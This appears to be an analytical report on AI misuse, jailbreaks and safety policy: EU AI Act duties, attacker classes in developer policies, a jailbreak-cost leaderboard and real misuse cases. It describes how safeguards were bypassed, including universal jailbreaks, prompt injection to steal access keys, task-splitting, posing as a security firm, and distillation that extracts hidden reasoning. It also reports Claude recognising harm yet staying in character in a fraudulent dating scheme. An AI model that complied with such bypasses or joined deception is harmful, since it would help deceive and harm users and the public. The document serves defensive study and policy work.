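Suppose the provider of the interview chatbot has trained it not to reveal other applicants' answers. Someone finds a jailbreak that gets past this restriction and posts it online, and thousands of applicants copy it.

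The argument for treating the use of a published jailbreak as foreseeable misuse begins with the definition, which requires only that the use depart from the intended purpose and result from foreseeable behaviour. Once thousands of people have used a jailbreak, a provider can hardly call the next use unforeseeable. Even if nobody could have predicted the jailbreak at launch, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that later monitoring reveals. The machinery standards offer a precedent, since a published jailbreak is a readily available object much as a roll of tape is. The 2026 bans also support this argument.

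On the other hand, under ISO 21448 the applicants' conduct would probably count as feature abuse, however common it became. Legislators also excused providers from specific additional training against foreseeable misuse, which suggests they did not have jailbreaks in mind. Neither objection is decisive, because the AI Act did not adopt the exclusion in ISO 21448, and a provider can respond to a jailbreak without retraining the model, for instance by filtering its outputs or removing its access to other applicants' files.

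The argument for calling it an attack is that the applicants exploit a vulnerability to alter the chatbot's outputs, which is almost exactly what Article 15 describes. Copying the jailbreak takes no skill, but Article 15 does not require any, and the vulnerability is the same however many people know about it. By the reasoning of ISO/SAE 21434, publication makes the attack a greater risk because more people can carry it out.

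The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is the weak point, because a provider could argue that applicants are authorised, since they have permission to use the chatbot. But a court could reasonably decide that they are unauthorised for this purpose, because they are neither the provider nor the employer, and permission to answer interview questions does not include permission to read other people's answers. Under NIST's AI 800-1, this would be unauthorised use by someone with legitimate access.

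Both articles probably apply. They impose duties on the provider rather than sorting conduct into exclusive categories, and Article 9 requires providers to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems work in combination. A provider that treated the jailbreak only as misuse could rely on the concession about training, and one that treated it only as an attack could leave a common and predictable harm out of its risk assessment. Even if the applicants are to blame, the provider's duties concern what it should have prepared for.

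Publishing a jailbreak makes a legal difference. While only its inventor knows it, Article 15 fits more naturally, because the provider may foresee that somebody will find a weakness but be unable to predict which one. After the jailbreak spreads, the argument under Article 9 becomes much stronger.

If the same jailbreak also works on the general-purpose model behind the chatbot, that model's provider does not have to choose between the two labels, because the Code explicitly mentions jailbreaking. However, the model provider's duty covers only systemic risks, which clearly include jailbreaks that unlock help with a biological weapon. A jailbreak that only exposes a few interview answers would be the responsibility of the chatbot's provider.

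The courts are unlikely to settle the question soon, since Articles 9 and 15 will not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying these articles, and the guidelines could clarify whether an authorised user can be an "unauthorised third party".

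## Attacker classes in AI developers' safety policies

The EU's Code of Practice requires each signatory to specify which attackers its security should stop, but leaves much of the choice to the company. The leading AI developers also make such choices in their voluntary policies on catastrophic risk. Each policy sets capability levels, called thresholds, at which a model could help cause severe harm, and links them to safeguards.

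In an AI developer's safety policy, an attacker's skill helps define the thresholds, because a model that lets a biology student make a known pathogen poses a different danger from one that helps a professional team design a new pathogen. Skill also determines how strong the safeguards need to be, because a filter that stops the student may not stop the team.

### Novices, experts and states in the thresholds

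Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, describes attackers in the most detail. For each of its four thresholds, it recommends which attackers the whole industry's safeguards should stop.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | Whom the safeguards should stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical or biological weapons** | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Individual users and relatively small teams |
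| **Novel chemical or biological weapons** | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes | Well-resourced and well-staffed attackers |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings** | Nobody in particular, since the danger is sabotage by the AI system | The AI system |
| **Automated research and development** | Potentially anyone, since faster AI progress could bring on the other threats | Users and thieves, including those backed by leading states, and malicious employees |

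The threshold for novel weapons covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise would otherwise be needed to develop such weapons. These weapons could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

The right-hand column is only a recommendation. Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally, arguing that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. For novel weapons, it plans to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as those it already uses against people with basic training. It may well do more, but the minimum it has committed to was designed for a much weaker attacker than the one described in the threshold.

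OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. The High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns help for novices. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the threshold is unclear about how many novices a model would have to enable, whether 0.01% or all of them.

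OpenAI defines the High threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can automate, such as a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target, rather than by who uses it. The same commentary points out that a model might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. In the terms of NIST's AI 800-1, the threshold captures automation better than attainment, so it could miss a model that mainly makes skilled attackers more successful.

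The April version (3.1) of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. The most serious are "Critical Capability Levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) has since added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. Google applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes a stricter security standard, "Security Level 2+", but notes that the framework still relies on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

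### Who was in and out of ASL-3

Anthropic once published a list of the attackers it would and would not try to stop. The list was part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that the company first activated in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out. A model needed them if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

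ASL-3 had a deployment standard, which dealt with misuse of a model through Anthropic's products, and a security standard, which dealt with theft of the weights. The deployment standard had no list of excluded attackers. It required safeguards that could withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and tests showing that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to succeed consistently. It therefore covered jailbreaks from the start, unlike the first MLCommons safety benchmark.

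Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a subject. Biosecurity experts it consulted stressed that making a biological weapon is a long and failure-prone process. A model could contribute most through repeated help over a long period, so the safeguards were not meant to keep every individual fact secret. Anthropic gives the chemical formula for sarin as an example of a fact that needs no protection.

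The security standard did separate attackers into two groups.

| Covered | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack |
| Corporate espionage teams | Employees who have access, or can request access, to systems that process the weights |
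| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Employees whom a state has compromised |
| Employees without access to those systems | |

Anthropic was not entirely consistent about state attackers. Its summary of the standard put "nation-state attackers" out of scope but listed undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups as covered, while the policy text excluded only programmes aimed specifically at Anthropic. Whether an attack was in scope therefore depended on how much effort the state put into it. Anthropic aimed to withstand a phishing email that a foreign intelligence service sent to thousands of companies, but not an operation against Anthropic that the service spent months planning.

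Anthropic's terms for insiders are also easy to misread. It called employees with access to the relevant systems "sophisticated" insiders and all other employees "basic" insiders, regardless of ability. A skilled hacker in the sales department would therefore be a basic insider.

Until May 2025, Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. The version history in Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote. In practice, the standard no longer covered the employees who could most easily copy the weights, though some controls on them remained. For example, anyone who needed access to the weights still had to give a reason and get a second person's approval.

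### The reasons for the exclusions, and the objections

Anthropic excluded states and the few comparable groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state that can already run a weapons programme gains little from a chatbot, even one that can help undergraduates. This argument is reasonable for a state's use of the model itself, but it depends on a test result that Anthropic did not yet have when it wrote the exclusion.

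In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic gives a different reason for excluding insiders. It argues that the danger from weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. The relatively few employees able to steal the weights would not change the risk much. At the threshold for automated AI research, the main danger was sabotage by an AI system, which does not require theft.

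However, a single employee who stole the weights could publish them. Everyone would then have a model without filters, monitoring or account bans, and the company could not take it back. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, reported that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked beyond recovery. The same objection applies to the argument about states, because an intelligence service that gains nothing from a stolen model could still lose control of its copy. Anthropic may be right that jailbreaks are a more likely route than theft, but its changelog contains no estimate for either.

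Critics also found a gap in how the standard treated the companies whose data centres host Claude. The standard covered corporate espionage teams, and some of these hosts compete with Anthropic and have physical access to the machines. If the hosts' staff counted as insiders, many of them were out of scope; otherwise, Anthropic had promised to protect the weights even from espionage teams with that access. The policy listed insiders as "internal employees", which favours the second reading. The ambiguity matters little if the main concern is a small terrorist group, but it shows how hard it is to define attacker classes that everyone interprets the same way.

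### What Anthropic changed later

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

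Anthropic's current policy also drops fixed lists of controls for future models. Anthropic found such lists too rigid and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue about its risks, and which actors the argument should address. The policy still uses the name ASL-3 for existing protections but no longer has a list of excluded attackers. It addresses states and insiders again at the threshold for automated research, where the recommended safeguards would have to restrain even the chief executive.

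In October 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to protect models at the lower level, ASL-2, against distillation. It reasoned that these models had not reached dangerous capabilities, so copying them would do little harm. This reasoning is based on the value of the target rather than the attacker's skill, so it would apply to novices and experts alike.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Words such as "sophisticated" and "well-resourced" are vague without a scale. In 2024, RAND provided one that divides operations to steal model weights into five classes of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report on protecting research know-how, reproduces the definitions.

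| Class | Typical operation | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | An amateur's attempt | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| **OC2** | A professional's opportunistic attack | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| **OC3** | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million |
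| **OC4** | A standard operation by a leading state group | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| **OC5** | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published work, for years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders may have no team and little money, so they do not fit the team size and budget figures for OC3. RAND put them in that class because defending against someone with inside access takes about as much investment as defending against the other attackers in it.

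Each class has a matching security level. A system at Security Level 3 (SL3), for example, can probably stop an OC3 attack. RAND claims less for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency might run a standard operation against one company and a top-priority one against another.

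RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, and RAND used the ratings to decide which protections to put at each security level. Eight methods were probably infeasible for the three lower classes but feasible for states. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a developer that planned only for known attacks would underestimate what states can do.

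Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered several attack methods feasible even for OC1 amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender has made a mistake, so the attacker's skill hardly matters.

Like SL3, Anthropic's ASL-3 covered organised crime and corporate espionage, but it was less ambitious about insiders. SL3 should stop insiders, including senior researchers, whereas ASL-3 excluded insiders with access to the weights from its scope.

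For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic now recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4. That should stop most standard operations by leading state groups, but it would not reliably stop a top-priority operation. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. The SL4 target is in some tension with the recommendation that even teams backed by leading states should gain no significant help from automated research models, since a state would probably give high priority to stealing such a model. Anthropic leaves room for a stricter standard by saying that security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers.

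RAND's attacker classes were designed to measure the ability to steal model weights, not the ability to jailbreak a model. RAND explicitly excluded misuse through a model's normal interface. A company could therefore protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service and still sell a chatbot that is vulnerable to a jailbreak posted on a web forum.

### Safeguards against non-state actors

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, reviews the defences against such users. It concentrates on non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It examines five practices at three levels:

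- **The model:** filtering dangerous material out of the training data, and further training, for example to refuse requests
- **Deployment:** monitoring how people use the model, and controlling who has access to it
- **Governance:** evaluating the model before release, to decide whether and how to release it

The focus on non-state actors leaves out some of the people who misuse AI, since Anthropic (2026) includes suspected state-sponsored groups among its recent cases. Non-state actors also vary widely in skill. They include lone students, terrorist organisations with trained chemists, and criminal groups that would count as OC3 in RAND's scheme.

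The five practices also fail in different ways. Monitoring and access controls work only while the developer runs the model, so they stop working if someone steals the weights. A thief can also often train the model to stop refusing requests. Filtering the training data might still help after theft or a jailbreak, because a model cannot easily output what it never learned, although a determined thief could try to teach it the missing material. A developer worried about jailbreaks might therefore rely on monitoring, while one worried about state attackers would need to rely more on protections inside the model and on preventing theft.

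### The price of a jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses whether deployed safeguards can stop the attackers in these policies. Working for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, the team tested Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 under almost identical conditions in July 2026.

Researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, or "attacker goals", with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for technical information that has little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half made the harmful intent obvious.

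Timm and colleagues then built jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. A program made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining components at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500. To save money, they tried every jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. They repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining jailbreaks on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

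| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

On the two weaker models, expertise raised the share of jailbreaks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks also tended to work in more domains. But they exploited the same sort of weakness as the random jailbreaks, and both did best in nearly the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert's skill was mostly in knowing which components to use, and an attacker with a few hundred dollars could make up for some of that skill by trying combinations at random.

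Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude, GPT or their previous versions. This is encouraging for the two developers, but finding none in 1,000 random attempts is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by this method, if one exists.

The expert in this study was also weaker than the skilled adversary that developers fear. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the target's responses, as MLCommons did in its jailbreak benchmark. The expert chose all 500 jailbreaks without tailoring them to a particular model. The leaderboard therefore tests models against an attacker who is stronger than a novice using other people's jailbreaks but weaker than an expert who studies one target.

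The counts are probably too low. When people labelled 600 responses, the automated evaluation had wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A successful jailbreak does not prove uplift, though, because the labellers were not specialists in weapons or hacking and checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, not whether it would work. The study shows how easily a user can get past the safeguards, but not how much closer the answers would bring that user to a weapon.

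*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, notes that the low prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report gives $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and the expert found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

RAND's budget for an OC1 amateur still easily covers both $58 and $278. The lower bound of $14,000 exceeds the OC2 budget but is a small fraction of the $1 million available to an OC3 criminal group. The comparison is rough because RAND's budgets are for theft, but it suggests that the result for Claude and GPT is much stronger evidence about amateurs than about the organised groups that ASL-3 was also meant to stop.

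Timm and colleagues stress that an attacker can choose between models. A terrorist group that fails with Claude can turn to a weaker model, if that model knows enough to be useful. One developer's safeguards may therefore protect its own product without much reducing the total risk. The same problem led Anthropic to separate its own plans from its recommendations to the industry.

### How repeated attempts add up

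A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but persistent attackers try more than once. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then over *k* attempts:

*Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

The term (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 50% in 69 and 63% in a hundred. If attempts were independent, the finding that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts would correspond to a success rate of about 7% per attempt.

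A hundred novices who each make one attempt have the same 63% chance of at least one success as one person who makes a hundred attempts, and a novice who succeeds could then publish the result. RAND similarly notes that its feasibility scores for theft describe a single operation, and that the chance of a breach rises if many groups try.

A single success may not help an attacker much, however. If a weapons project needs 20 separate answers from a model and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the attacker would need about 2,000 attempts, which would give the developer many chances to notice. A universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time would reduce that to about 27. This is why Anthropic tries to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, and why FAR.AI counts them instead of isolated successes.

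Account bans lower the chance that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. If each failed attempt carries a 10% chance of a ban and the attacker has only one account, a later attempt can succeed only if the account has survived every earlier failure. Failures can also be correlated. If half of all attackers use a method that never works and the other half succeed 2% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%, but repetition helps only the second half.

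| Attempts | Independent attempts | 10% chance of a ban after each failure | Half the attackers have no chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **10** | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| **100** | 63% | 9% | 43% |
| **1,000** | Almost 100% | 9% | 50% |

These percentages are illustrative, since real rates of success and banning vary widely. In this example, bans can matter more than a modest improvement in a filter. With one account, the attacker's chance never rises much above 9%, no matter how many attempts they plan to make. But if the attacker can open a new account after each ban, using ten accounts brings the chance back up to about 62%. Bans therefore work only as well as the checks that make new accounts hard to get, and they have no effect on someone running stolen or openly available weights.

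Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. The formula assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure, which is true of a novice who pastes in one jailbreak after another. A skilled adversary uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, so *p* rises. The success rate of PRISM Eval's adaptive tool rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Five independent attempts at 8% would have produced at least one success only 34% of the time.

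Developers can also learn from attempted attacks. Anthropic aims to reinforce its filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, and it pays outside researchers to report universal ones. If making a weapon takes months of repeated questions, an attacker whose jailbreak stops working after a week has to find another, and risks detection each time. But the developer has to notice the jailbreak first, and a skilled adversary has a strong reason to use it sparingly.

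## Anthropic's 2026 report on real misuse of Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, presents case studies of some of the misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They cover seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The actors include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Except in one distillation case, none of the actors used Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

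In the cyber cases, Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth, which roughly means how fast an operation runs, how many targets it can handle and how far it gets into each. These are investigators' judgements rather than measurements, because nobody could run the same operation without Claude for comparison.

Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The number of state hackers in the report is therefore no guide to their share of all misusers. The report probably overrepresents skilled actors, who are probably underrepresented in incident counts based on press coverage.

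### Four cases on the grid

| Case | Who acted | Role of the AI system | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Espionage in Ukraine and Europe** | Suspected Russian state-linked hackers | Tool | High |
| **Fake dating profiles** | A China-based app studio | Tool | Low, at least in handling AI models |
| **Raids on AI companies** | A financially motivated, Russian-speaking actor | Tool and target | High |
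| **Illicit distillation** | Operators whom Anthropic links to Alibaba | Mainly target | High |

The espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation. The hackers used AI at every stage, from researching targets and setting up phishing sites to running commands inside victims' networks and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt any that had been caught.

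The main uplift was speed. Defenders normally slow spies down by learning to detect their tools, which the spies then have to replace. Anthropic thinks capable attackers could now, at least in theory, replace tools faster than defenders can detect them. The report does not describe the group jailbreaking Claude, so the case belongs in the bottom left cell of the grid, with the professional criminal who asks for ordinary coding help. Anthropic disrupted the operation and shared what it knew with authorities and other companies, but the group had already stolen a great deal of data, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

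The app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users, who paid to keep chatting. Hired workers handled tasks Claude could not, such as appearing on live video calls. Claude provided uplift in scale, with about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks.

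The studio did not need a jailbreak either. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The studio did get around Anthropic's regional restrictions by buying access through resellers. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. The case fits best in the top left cell because the studio needed little skill to misuse Claude, though it was skilled enough to hide features from app-store reviewers.

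Before turning to the AI industry, the third actor had broken into hotel-booking and financial companies and tried to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one set of stolen data. It then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment that made the environment reveal the vendor's access keys for several companies' models. This is prompt injection by an outsider for criminal gain. Google DeepMind's researchers had found no example of it in the press reports they studied from 2023 and early 2024.

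The stolen keys let the actor run further attacks at the vendor's expense and made the activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. The actor used AI agents working in parallel to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic reports that every attempt to gain it failed and that Anthropic's own systems were not breached. The case belongs in both columns because the actor used one AI system as a tool while attacking others.

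None of the four cases belongs in the top right cell, where a novice defeats a safeguard with little effort, but another case in the report comes close. A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for help with a report on political unrest. Claude refused, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control.

### The largest distillation campaign

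Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report adds a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, who had over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

Anthropic says the operators made Claude write out its reasoning, which is more useful for training than a finished answer, and used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models. They also used Claude to help with their own AI research. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly switched to a second pool.

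Another company, which Anthropic does not name in this case, tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. MLCommons left this kind of feedback loop out of its benchmarks. The campaign is also a rare documented example, outside research, of a well-resourced adversary adapting to a deployed model's defences.

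Anthropic has responded with filters that detect extraction, identity checks for suspicious accounts and changes that make Claude's reasoning harder to obtain. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not measure how much the campaigns improved the Qwen models.

### Why distillation fits badly in a list of misuse

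Distillation is also a standard training method that AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. A campaign is illicit when it is done without permission, usually with fraud to get access.

Distillers collect Claude's answers to reproduce its abilities in another model, whereas people in the other six areas of Anthropic's report use the output directly, for example to deceive a dating-app customer or break into a ministry. Each answer distillers collect may be a harmless piece of code, so a judge that looks at one response at a time, like the one in AILuminate, could pass every answer in the campaign. Distillation also harms the developer first, while most harm taxonomies list harms to users and the public.

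Distillation doesn't look much like a conventional security breach either. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in July 2026, in which operators manipulated the model's responses to reveal reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden. It stresses that they broke no encryption and compromised no database. According to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026), Google similarly calls such campaigns intellectual property theft through legitimate access routes.

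A distiller who extracts hidden reasoning has defeated a safeguard, so this is an attack on the system. Distillation is harder to call an attack when someone pays for an account, asks ordinary questions and trains a model on the visible answers. That person has broken the terms of service but has not disrupted, evaded or compromised anything in the model. The case of the Chinese company SenseTime is even harder to classify. According to Anthropic, its training material included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, so it could copy some of Claude's abilities without sending those prompts itself.

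The best argument for keeping distillation in a harm taxonomy is that people can later use the copied model to do harm, since it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic also found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the collected conversations contain little about either subject. In this respect distillation resembles theft of the weights. It makes more sense to list it as an attack that can lead to misuse than as a kind of misuse, because the people who do harm with the copy may have no connection to the people who made it.

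### Safeguards built for novices

A refusal rate can reveal little about how well safeguards stop a skilled user. Anthropic's report describes an Iranian actor who was building malware and phishing pages to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten requests that were malicious on their face, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards were less consistent when the actor split the work into smaller, harmless-looking tasks. The actor still ended up with working tools. A Russian-speaking malware developer described by OpenAI had used much the same approach a year earlier.

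Anthropic designed its main biological filter to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. Two researchers working on toxins in state-supported programmes therefore met little resistance, and Anthropic says "this was by design". It does not claim that either of them intended harm, and both described largely medical aims. But an expert with bad intentions could describe a project in the same way, and openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor.

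In another case, a researcher was studying how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The filter on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the requests, so the researcher could use only the weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help and that the uplift was limited.

Anthropic concentrated on novices because tests of its 2025 models showed that they were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and has put stronger restrictions on recent ones. Anthropic argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for verified users, because a filter cannot detect an expert's intent.

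### The November 2025 espionage campaign

The Russian operation had a well-known predecessor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently.

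Unlike the Russian hackers, this group is known to have deceived Claude, by posing as a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests. The group therefore evaded a safeguard and then used Claude as a tool, like the novice who pastes in a jailbreak, but with far more resources. AILuminate's "knowledgeable" user does much the same. Keeping up such a deception through a whole espionage campaign may take more skill, but the idea behind it was simple.

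In 2025 this way of working was unusual enough to warrant its own report. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen it among every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It spread partly because anyone can download software that coordinates AI agents for an attack.

### How much AI helps experts and amateurs

Anthropic concludes from its cyber cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported this as the end of state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals.

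Anthropic's 2026 report describes a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine that exposed the personal details of people linked to a political movement. The campaign ran for a month on stolen access keys. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into advanced threats.

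It is unclear whether this activist was ever low-level. The activist built a custom scanning tool and exploited a previously undocumented flaw, but Claude helped develop the exploit, and investigators saw only what the activist could do with Claude. Claude may have given a novice the abilities of an expert, or let an expert do the work of a team. In NIST's AI 800-1, the first would be accessibility and the second automation. The evidence for automation is much stronger, since several operators handled dozens of victims at once and some breaches took only two or three hours. However, several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step.

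Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Consistent with the case studies, it concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. But directing a group of AI agents well is also a skill, and an attacker who is very good at it could still look like an amateur to someone who only checks for hacking expertise.

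Google's view changed in the same direction during 2026. In February, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By May, Google was describing AI use on an industrial scale, and in November it reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) covers the September edition. The word "reach" in its title is more careful than "sophistication", because an attacker can reach many more targets without learning new skills.

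Misuse looks more modest in OpenAI's recent reports. In February 2026 OpenAI found that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to write posts, format data and help automate logins. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operation had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and that much of what the centre published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

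The companies probably disagree less than these summaries suggest, because the OpenAI examples are all influence operations. Anthropic also found that most of the influence content it discovered attracted little or no real engagement, and that the widest audiences came from state media outlets that already had them. AI reduces the labour of writing articles but can't make anyone read them, whereas a hacker can use the labour AI saves to attack more victims.

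### Evidence from companies about their own products

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products and their own success in stopping misuse. The training company AI CERTs mentions that some researchers, whom it does not name, urge caution about the 2025 espionage campaign because of "limited independent validation". Their concern is reasonable because outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, and only the company knows how it chose its cases.

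The companies also have an interest in what they report. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) summarises the November findings and also promotes Google's AI security product. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distillation, and Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents those findings as accusations. Anthropic's admissions that its safeguards failed are easier to believe, since it had little to gain from making them.

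In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel is more favourable. He praises Anthropic's transparency and is most encouraged that the company detected and disrupted the attempts. However, the report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted, so it doesn't show how many the company missed. Some of the disruptions were also temporary or partial. The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a national surveillance system that ran on local computers, so banning the account stopped further development but not the surveillance.

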